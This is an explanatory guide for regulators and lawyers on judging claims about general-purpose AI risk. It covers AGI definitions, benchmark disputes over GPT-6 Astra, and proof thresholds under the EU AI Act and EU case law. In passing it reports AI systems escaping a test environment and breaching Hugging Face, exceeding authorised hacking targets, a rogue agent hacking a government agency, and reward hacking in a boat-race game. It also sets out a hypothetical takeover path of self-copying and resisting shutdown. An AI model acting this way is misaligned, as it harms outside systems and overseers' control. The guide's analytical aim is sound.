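# How Regulators and Lawyers Should Evaluate Claims About General-Purpose AI Risk

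## The claims being made and who has to judge them

General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can do many different kinds of task, unlike a program that only reads number plates. Regulators, judges and lawyers now have to act on claims that this technology will cause great harm, and on claims that it will not. Many of these claims are about systems that nobody has built yet.

Four examples from 2026 show the range of claims about AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans over the next decade at more than 10 percent, in a post that the news agency AFP described in Gulf News. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that artificial general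 intelligence has arrived (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment (roughly, its models pursuing aims that nobody gave them) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*).

These four claims are of different kinds. Outsiders can check a software flaw once the finder publishes it, though Anthropic said it could discuss only 1 percent of the bugs at the time. Hubinger's figure is a forecast. Huang's declaration depends on how the term is defined, and he has a financial interest in it because he sells the chips. The "low" rating is a company's judgement of its own products. Sorting the speakers into alarmists and optimists would not help an official much, because three of the four claims come from Anthropic or its staff, and the forecast and the rating do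 not contradict each other. The rating covers the models Anthropic has now, while the forecast covers whatever the industry builds by the mid-2030s.

### What the words mean

For lawyers and officials, a risk claim is a statement that a particular AI system will, could or will not cause a particular harm. Both the system and the harm need definitions.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, applies "general-purpose AI" broadly. It includes image generators, agents that act on a computer with little supervision, and even programs that predict the structure of proteins, since people can adapt those to many tasks. Developers train such a system on examples rather than writing its behaviour by hand. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside a large network until it performs well. Nobody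 can tell from the code what the finished model will do, so people have to find out by testing it, and this causes much of the trouble with risk claims.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that Huang offered none. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the most capable people at nearly all cognitive work. Claims about extinction are mostly about superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warns of such outcomes, told AFP that these fears do not concern current systems. Evidence that a model is general-purpose is easy to find, but it does not show that the model is an AGI, and evidence of AGI would not by itself show that superintelligence is near.

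A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or comparable damage, and each law that uses the term sets its own threshold. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Every existential risk is catastrophic, but a catastrophe such as a pandemic that killed ten million people would leave humanity's long-run prospects intact. People often conflate the two. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, quotes a regulatory filing in which Anthropic told investors that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A lawyer should read that phrase as two claims that need different evidence.

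The term "systemic risk" can mislead in a different way, because its meaning varies by source. In the European Union's 2024 AI Act, it means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues apply it to risks that result from widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

People call all of this "risk" in everyday speech. In a stricter sense, risk means that someone can estimate the probabilities from data. If 50,000 of a motor insurer's million drivers had an accident last year, the insurer can estimate next year's rate at about 5 percent. If drivers and roads stay much the same, chance alone will move that figure by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Deep uncertainty means that nobody can estimate the probabilities from the data, and informed people disagree about how to work them out. People can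 still give numbers, but those numbers reflect how strongly they believe something.

The insurer's method of counting past cases says little about extinction, because there are none to count. If an event has failed to happen in n comparable trials, the standard calculation excludes, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten generations of models without an extinction, that limit is about 26 percent per generation. At that rate, the chance of extinction over ten more generations would be about 95 percent, so the record is consistent with both a forecast near zero and a forecast near certainty. Even this calculation assumes that the next ten generations will resemble the last ten, which is the point in dispute.

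Smaller incidents have occurred. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June 2026, the first known case of its kind. The Bloomberg editorial attributes recent rogue-AI incidents largely to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix. Whether a hacked agency is strong or weak evidence about the risk of extinction is a matter of judgement that counting incidents cannot settle.

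Apart from the missing record, claims are hard to judge because the system in question often does not exist yet, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new one. Sometimes the system does exist, but the tests are no longer adequate. Anthropic has an unreleased model that it calls "Model 2", and in its risk report, as quoted by Axios, the company expresses less confidence than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in capability.

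The best AI systems improve from month to month, so a survey of the evidence can be out of date before a committee has finished reading it. Laws can fall behind too, since major legislation usually takes years. Some rules, for instance, decide which developers have duties by how much computing power went into training a model. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model answers, which a training threshold does not count. Progress has also sped up. In November 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

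Finally, the developers hold much of the evidence. They know what went into the training data, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they have stronger models in-house than the public can use. Outside reviewers get access only under conditions. METR's November findings were redacted, and the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish justified them by citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of giving rivals a roadmap. These may be good reasons, but outsiders cannot verify them.

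Reassuring claims have this problem as much as alarming ones. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose reviewers saw some non-public material, found that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. This finding concerns the company's argument and does not show that the risk was high.

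Deep uncertainty applies to only some AI risks. Bengio and colleagues describe robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for risks from future capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They include four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, which is a sensible way to plan when nobody can defend a single forecast. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific". Abbass is right if that means no dataset produces them. But this doesn't show that the danger is small, and Abbass also wants governments to regulate.

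### Who has to judge, and what they decide

Regulators write detailed rules under a statute or enforce them, so they have to decide whether a particular model or company has broken them. The European Commission, for example, can impose large fines under the AI Act. According to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'*, it has hired METR, the testing company EquiStamp and the research group Epoch AI to help its officials spot signs of models escaping human oversight. The headline quotes Beth Barnes, who heads METR, which has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The Commission is therefore taking advice from people who know the companies and hold strong views on the question, though it would struggle to find experts with neither trait.

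Legislators decide whether there should be a legal limit at all. They can act on a forecast without proof, which is why so many of the largest claims go to governments first. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took theirs to the UN Security Council in September 2026, and more than 20 countries signed an open letter stating that AI must remain under human control. Legislators do not always have to settle who is right. The Bloomberg editorial argues against panic but still asks Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, a measure that someone far more worried could also support.

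Judges have less room because they must decide disputes between particular parties, on the evidence those parties bring, and usually cannot wait for the science to improve. They may have to rule on whether a developer must pay for a harm, or whether a regulator had good enough grounds for an order. Bengio and colleagues point out that the first question is hard because it can be difficult to trace a harm to a specific design choice, and because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user.

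A lawyer who advises a developer has to decide which risks the client must disclose, and may draft the risk claims. Companies list dangers in filings to investors partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so Anthropic's sentence about existential risks is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks they are. A lawyer who questions an expert witness has the narrower job of finding the step in the reasoning with the least support.

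### Two ways to be wrong

An official can act on a warning that turns out to be false (a false positive) or ignore one that turns out to be true (a false negative). Reassuring claims can lead to the same two errors. For example, an official who believes a false claim that the risk is low commits a false negative.

Acting early and waiting for conclusive data both carry risks, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Early action can entrench rules that do not work or do harm, while waiting can leave society exposed. A needless restriction may delay useful work in medicine or research, and a missed danger may be impossible to undo. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) for anyone to download, nobody can recall them.

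How probable an alarm must be to justify acting on it depends on the stakes. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, M the loss from ignoring a true one, and p the probability that the alarm is true. If the measure would prevent the harm, acting has the lower expected loss when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). If M is 99 times F, the break-even probability is 1 percent. Barnes argues along these lines that even a 1 percent chance of an AI takeover is too great a risk to accept for getting the benefits of AI sooner.

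The same formula shows how the argument can go wrong. If M is large enough, any p above zero will justify almost any measure, including measures against an invented danger. High stakes lower the probability an official needs in order to act, but they are not evidence that the danger is that probable. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can measure p.

Given the same evidence, an official can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A stricter test for warnings means fewer false alarms but more missed risks. Better evidence, and a better reading of it, can reduce both errors. People disagree about how far the law should act before the evidence is complete, but both sides need to know how good the evidence is.

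### The order of the work

Regulators and lawyers can evaluate a claim in eight steps, from reading the headline to making a decision. The same steps apply whether the claim is "the risk is low" or "AI could kill all humans".

1. **Restate the claim.** Write down which system, what harm, by when and how likely. If the speaker has left one of these out, ask.
2. **Find the legal test.** A legislator, an agency and a civil court need different amounts of proof. This comes early because it fixes how much evidence will be enough.
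3. **Trace the pathway.** Set out the chain of events by which the model would lead to the harm, including what people would have to do or fail to do along the way.
4. **Weigh the evidence** for each link separately. Strong evidence that a model can find software flaws is no evidence that it would choose to use them.
5. **Test the numbers.** Find out whether a probability comes from data, from a model or from someone's judgement.
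6. **Check the source.** A financial or political interest is a reason to look harder at a claim. It does not make the claim false.
7. **Grade the claim.** It is credible if its steps are specified and others can check the evidence for each, and speculative if at least one step lacks such evidence, though it may still be true. A claim is inflated if the speaker states it more strongly than the evidence allows.
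8. **Respond**, with a measure that fits the grade, the stakes and the legal power available. Sometimes that is a ban or a damages award, and sometimes it is an order to hand over the missing test results.

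## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

Nobody can confirm or refute the sentence "AGI threatens humanity", because people disagree about which systems would count as AGI, and "threatens" could mean anything from a remote possibility to a disaster already under way. The sentence needs to be rewritten before an official starts gathering evidence on it, or the evidence will be about several different things.

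### The eight slots

A risk claim can be checked once it specifies the system, its capability, the actor, the harm, the pathway to that harm, the time window, the baseline without AI, and an observation that would count against the claim.

The system is a particular model in a particular condition, including its tools and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, describes expert-led tests without the usual safeguards, in which Astra could use unknown flaws to run code of its choosing inside well-defended browsers. The launch version refuses even to write a demonstration exploit. "Astra can break into a browser" is therefore true of the model as tested, but whether it is true of the product depends on how well the refusals withstand attempts to bypass them.

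The capability should be something a tester could set as a task. The actor is whoever uses the system, or the system itself if the claim is that it will act without instructions. The claim should specify the kind and size of the harm. One line is enough to describe the pathway at this stage. The time window needs an end date, because a forecast without one can never be proved wrong. The baseline is what the same actor could do without AI, or with older AI. For instance, criminals broke into hospital networks long before chatbots existed.

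The hardest part of restating a claim is usually naming an observation that would count against it, and the person making the claim should be the one to name it. If no result would change that person's mind, evidence cannot help evaluate the claim.

The list leaves out probability because a probability applies to the whole claim, and "10 percent" means little until the listener knows what it refers to. The speaker should also approve the restated claim, because the official might otherwise refute something the speaker didn't say.

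### Three claims inside one sentence

"AGI threatens humanity" could stand for many claims. The table fills in the slots for three of them, one about a system in use, one about a foreseeable successor and one about a hypothetical system. The dates and figures are illustrative.

| Slot | Hospital claim (in use) | Pathogen claim (successor) | Takeover claim (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards bypassed | The next major model from a leading developer | An AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work |
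| Capability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in browsers | Corrects a novice's mistakes in laboratory work with viruses | Works for months without people and hides its aims from them |
| Actor | A criminal gang | A small group with no specialist training | The AI itself |
| Harm | Deaths from delayed treatment at 50 or more hospitals | An outbreak that kills over a million people | Human extinction |
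| Pathway | The gang enters hospital networks and locks the records | The group makes a virus and releases it | The AI copies itself beyond its developer's reach and resists shutdown |
| Time window | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
| Baseline | What such gangs achieved in 2025 | What the group could do with textbooks and a search engine | The chance of extinction from other causes |
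| Would count against it | Skilled testers fail to bypass the safeguards | Novices with the model do no better in a laboratory trial than novices without it | Three more generations of models never try to evade oversight, in tests that reliably catch planted attempts |

None of these versions contains the word AGI. They also differ so much in scale that good evidence for the claim about fifty hospitals does not by itself support the takeover claim, which concerns all of humanity.

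The hospital claim can be checked against direct evidence. Testers can try the model itself and repeat each other's work, and hospitals and the police keep records of attacks. OpenAI's browser tests are already relevant to the capability slot, but they do not show that a gang could get round the safeguards or that it would do more damage with Astra than without it.

The system in the pathogen claim does not exist yet or exists only inside a company. Outsiders can test today's models and extend the trend, but trends in AI sometimes jump. On a set of exploit-writing tasks that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent and its successor, Astra, scored 39 percent, so Sol's score would have been a very poor guide to Astra's. The developer may have internal test results for the next model, and a regulator should ask for them. Sam Altman of OpenAI offered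 less in an interview with Axios (2026), asking people to "take our word for it" that far more capable models were coming soon. Useful follow-up questions would be which model he meant, what it would be more capable at, and by what date. Once the model ships, anyone can compare it with the answers.

Nobody can test the system in the takeover claim, so support for the claim has to come from theory, experiments on weaker models as stand-ins, and expert judgement. An experiment might show whether current models hide their aims under pressure. That result is evidence about only one part of the claim, and applying it to a far more capable system is still an inference. The claim may still be true, but a court or agency that demands direct tests of the system is asking for evidence that cannot exist.

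Speakers often switch from one AI system to another without noticing. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society pointed out, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra afterwards to formalise and verify it. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI's internal systems can do, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

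### Four attempts to pin down AGI

The term "AGI" doesn't specify a capability, despite attempts to define it. OpenAI and Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, had money at stake in the term's meaning for years.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard, this means the system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing each action. Someone could in principle test for both requirements, but they would first have to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, whether the humans are average workers or specialists, and whether physical work such as plumbing counts. Different answers could shift the date when AGI is judged to have arrived by years.

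A contract needs a firmer definition of AGI than the charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than the charter's definition because accountants can count profits. However, the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits, which has to be forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, since a company with mediocre software might pass if it had no competitors, and a price war might make a company with brilliant software fail.

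Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could determine that it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The two companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Contracts often send a disputed valuation to an expert in the same way. This stops one party from judging its own case, but the experts still need criteria for recognising AGI. In February 2026 the companies affirmed that the "contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged, but the passage that Willison quotes does not include the definition.

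In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. Both companies had strong reasons to define AGI well and plenty of lawyers to help, but they replaced it with a date and a sum of money. Anyone drafting a statute might likewise choose terms that are easier to check.

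Other definitions of AGI add to the difficulty. METR describes a five-level scale from Google DeepMind that classes ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging AGI", and another definition that requires the world economy to grow by 10 percent a year. The claim that AGI is here can therefore be true at DeepMind's lowest level but far from true under the growth definition.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to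 an account by The New Stack that Siegler quotes. OpenAI made no formal AGI claim on its launch page.

This is a claim about capability, so the harm and pathway slots do not apply. The system slot is filled, but Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold for the capability, so no observation could count against the claim. Brockman was fairly open about this in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recalling that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would recognise that AGI had arrived, and saying that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

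The claim that Astra is AGI can be tested against OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which sets multistep office workflows, it scored 41.4 percent against Sol's 18.1. These gains are progress towards autonomy, but a pass rate does not show that a model outperforms people unless people have taken the same test. Tech Trenches, a software newsletter, noticed that OpenAI left out its results on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the one closest to the charter's definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra ranked well below where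 Sol had. The launch evidence does not establish that Astra meets the charter's definition, but it does not rule it out either, since even GDPval tests single tasks and not whole jobs.

The most widely repeated score was 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark places a model in simple game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard setup and 99.9 percent under a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

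Both runs used the same model, and the setups differed mainly in what they kept from earlier work. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that Astra writes. The adapted setup also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. With effort at the maximum in both, the standard setup scored 62.7 percent and the adapted setup scored 98.6 percent, so the setup accounts for nearly all of the gap between the headline scores. With effort turned off, the adapted setup still scored 96.7 percent.

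Each score is useful for a different purpose. The adapted setup is a fair test of what a customer can get, because OpenAI's products, like a person playing these games, remember what happened a minute ago. The standard setup is better for comparing companies because it gives every developer's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass under it. A litigant can go wrong by comparing scores from different setups. OpenAI's results table puts Astra's 99.9 percent, from the adapted setup, beside 7.8 percent for Sol, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure comes from the standard setup. Under the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still far above Sol's score. OpenAI knew how much the setup mattered, because it had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores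 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled its scores.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that even a top score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It later called Astra a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The launch page also contains claims that are more useful to a regulator than its statement about the AGI era. OpenAI stated that Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework, and that the model discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws during one evaluation. OpenAI said it was disclosing the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm or deny that the flaws are real. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

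### Doing without the word

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an unscientific myth in *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). He says the myth rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires and an instinct for self-preservation (anthropomorphism), and that a machine which calculates better than people would gain unlimited physical power (omnipotence). Mueller argues that the myth draws attention away from the harm people do with AI applications and encourages sweeping, potentially authoritarian controls on information technology.

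Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* gives some of the reasoning. Mueller discusses a boat-racing video game in which an AI scored more points by circling the course than by winning the race. Mueller considers this a fault in the reward system that programmers can fix, not a sign that the machine has a will of its own. Mueller also argues that a data centre cannot maintain itself or act in the physical world without people, and that AI is many applications, which existing law already covers. For example, copyright law applies to scraped data, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical uses.

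Mueller is right that the term is badly defined, as OpenAI's own contract history shows. But the conclusion about danger does not follow, because a badly defined term can still refer to a real hazard. Many risk claims require only that an AI do something its makers did not intend, as the AI in the boat race did without wanting anything. The pathogen claim requires a competent machine, not an omnipotent one, and a few people with a laboratory.

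The point about fixing faults is stronger. OpenAI tested whether models given a very hard or impossible hacking task would go beyond their authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Developers can evidently train out some misbehaviour. But OpenAI based the test on an incident in which its models had escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fix came after the break-in, and although that is tolerable for some harms, it would be too late to help with others.

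Mueller's reassurance that "AI cannot escape human control, because it depends on people for power and hardware" should also be restated using the eight slots. It is about current systems and has no end date. An AI that rented its own computers and kept running for a month after its developer tried to shut it down would be strong evidence against it.

The best reply to Mueller is to accept the complaint about the word and stop using it. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) says that a legal definition should cover the cases that need regulation and few others, and that people should be able to tell whether it applies to them. In the EU, these requirements follow from the principles of proportionality and legal certainty. In the United States, a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett doubts that any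 definition of general intelligence could meet these requirements, and suggests that lawmakers name particular capabilities that might lead to AGI.

Schuett gives the example of recursive self-improvement, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, this definition covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself. Schuett accepts that definitions based on capabilities alone cover too much, and recommends combining capabilities with other elements, such as the application or the technical method. A usable version might cover a general-purpose model that can design and train a more capable successor without human help.

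Part of the worry about AGI is that one system would combine many skills, and a list of separate capabilities could miss a danger that comes from the combination. A restated claim can avoid this by naming the combination. The takeover claim in the table does so and is still clear enough to argue about.

### Whether a model is the right thing to regulate

Even when a claim specifies a capability well, it can be unclear which system the claim should name. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation. A program that screens tenants and a program that scores borrowers raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model can do those jobs and also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer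 code. These uses have different dangers and share little except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues describe rules written around those properties as broad in scope and shallow in substance, because they are easy to apply but barely address harm.

Wang and colleagues add that nobody can properly evaluate a general-purpose model in isolation. It has no single purpose to test against, unlike a tenant-screening program, whose predictions a tester can compare with what happened. Its behaviour also changes with the instructions and further training that other firms add. Wang and colleagues criticise California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill, for requiring developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, when much depends on how people later use it. They would generally regulate uses and consequences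 instead. They also warn that companies design around technical rules. When the EU regulated crops made with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation to induce mutations, which may be no safer.

The argument works well for hiring, lending and legal drafting. It works less well where the danger exists before anyone has chosen a use. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during testing, so there was no deployer and no application for a use-based rule to cover. A model that can find unknown software flaws also keeps that ability in every industry that uses it, and separate rules for each industry would not address the model as the common source of the risk. Wang and colleagues themselves note that a small number of upstream developers control access to the models, which makes those developers a practical place to intervene.

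They also make an exception for rules aimed at the technology, which they say can be justified if three conditions hold: rules about uses are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. They suggest that catastrophic risks may qualify, because a remedy after the event may come too late. This is in some tension with their requirement that the harm be "plausible and evidence-based", since they accept that catastrophic harms have little or no historical data behind them. How far the exception applies to such harms depends on what counts as evidence for something that has never happened.

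For a claim about unfair hiring, the system slot should name the hiring product and the employer who uses it. A test of the underlying model will do little to settle the claim. For the pathogen claim, the slot should name the model itself, because the model could give the same help through any product built on it.

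## Finding the level of proof the law requires

Once a claim is specific enough to check, an official needs to know how much evidence is enough, which varies from law to law. The same test results on a model's help with pathogens could be enough to require the developer to investigate and to justify a formal warning to a regulator, but far too weak to justify taking the model off the market. It is therefore more useful to ask a lawyer whether the evidence meets the threshold for the specific action the official wants to take than to ask whether the risk is real.

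### Reading the provision

The lawyer should start with the legal power, rather than the risk. A power to demand documents, order a fix or halt a product comes from a particular provision, which normally sets the threshold for using it in a short phrase such as "reason to suspect" or "will endanger". The lawyer then has to find out who carries the burden of proof (and so loses if the evidence is missing), how sure the decision-maker must be, and how closely a court will check the decision afterwards.

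People easily confuse the size of a risk with the degree of certainty about it. Suppose a statute lets an agency act against a risk of death of at least 1 in 1,000, and the agency must show that such a risk more likely than not exists. The agency has to be more than 50 percent sure that the risk is 1 in 1,000 or higher, but it does not have to show that anyone will probably die.

The difference can decide a case. Suppose the evidence supports a 60 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 40 percent chance that it is 1 in 100. The average risk is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.00406, or about 1 in 250, which is four times the statutory figure. The agency still loses, because it is only 40 percent sure that the risk reaches 1 in 1,000. It would win with the same evidence under a statute that let it act on the average. Officials rarely have figures this precise for AI, but they face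 the same choice between tests whenever a danger is probably small but could be very large.

### The AI Act's rising thresholds

For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act requires more evidence as the consequences for the company become more serious.

Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, sets the lowest threshold. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Foreseeable effects are enough, so nobody needs to have been hurt yet. But the word "specific" excludes many risks. If a small model that anyone can download writes scam emails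 as well as the most advanced one, those scams are not a systemic risk, even if the police have documented them thoroughly.

Article 55 requires the providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks, so a provider has to start looking for these risks well before a regulator could order it to change anything. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks these providers must address. A provider therefore cannot leave loss of control out of its assessment on the grounds that it is science fiction, though it can still argue that its own model poses little such risk.

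The next step is a warning from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, where it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. Suspicion requires little evidence, but "concrete identifiable" requires the panel to point to a particular model and a harm it can describe. "AI could kill everyone" would fail, however probable it is, because it identifies no model. The European Commission's *Recital 163* page explains that alerts trigger follow-ups such as investigations. The low standard of evidence makes sense because a mistaken alert would mean some time and paperwork for the company.

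The Commission needs more before it can demand changes to a model. Under Article 93, a formal evaluation under Article 92 must have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. A newspaper investigation, a nonprofit's paper or the panel's alert can lead to that evaluation but cannot replace it. "Concern" is well short of proof that harm will occur, while "substantiated" presumably means that the Commission must have evidence it can set out and defend. Courts have not yet settled the meaning because the powers are too new. Although the demand is called a "request" in Article 93, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

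Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The only threshold for this is the phrase "necessary and appropriate" at the top of the article. Read literally, the article sets its loosest test for the harshest measure. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A careful official would want at least as much evidence for a recall as for mitigation.

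These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, beginning with requests for documents and information. The European Commission's August announcement doesn't mention any use of them. Early use may also be hard to see from outside, because the Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and was already holding them before August. The lack of a published decision is therefore weak evidence that the AI Office is satisfied with the models on the market.

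### What counts as "purely hypothetical"

A provider that received an Article 93 decision could challenge it in the EU courts, which would probably look to cases about antibiotics and pesticides. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance decided in 2002.

In 1998 the Council, which represents the EU member states' governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, which would make related human medicines useless. The science was incomplete, and the EU's committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, challenged the ban in court and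 lost.

The court held that authorities may act without conclusive proof, before a risk's reality and seriousness are fully apparent. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, one based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk. The court added that an authority cannot insist on zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product will never do harm. An authority may also depart from its expert committee's advice if it gives reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

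The evidence in *Pfizer* included an experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. Experiments that use today's models as stand-ins for a superintelligent one support a weaker inference. In *Pfizer*, the drug, the bacteria and the patients all existed, and the uncertainty was about how often resistance spread. Under the *Pfizer* test, the claim that a particular model may escape its test environment is no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI's models have done it. The claim that a future system will take over the world would probably not support an order against a product now on sale, unless someone could show how that product contributes to the danger.

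Later judgments have kept the test and given more detail on the evidence. In *Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019), French activists who had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller argued in their defence that the EU's pesticide rules breached the precautionary principle, under which authorities may take protective action before a risk is scientifically certain. The Court of Justice upheld the rules and confirmed that the principle justifies restrictions where studies cannot settle whether a risk exists or how large it is, but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises. The authority must identify the possible harm, then assess the risk comprehensively using the most reliable data and the latest international research. The court also held that authorities must not automatically give the most weight to the applicant's own studies. This matters for AI because the developer ran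 many of the tests and owns the results.

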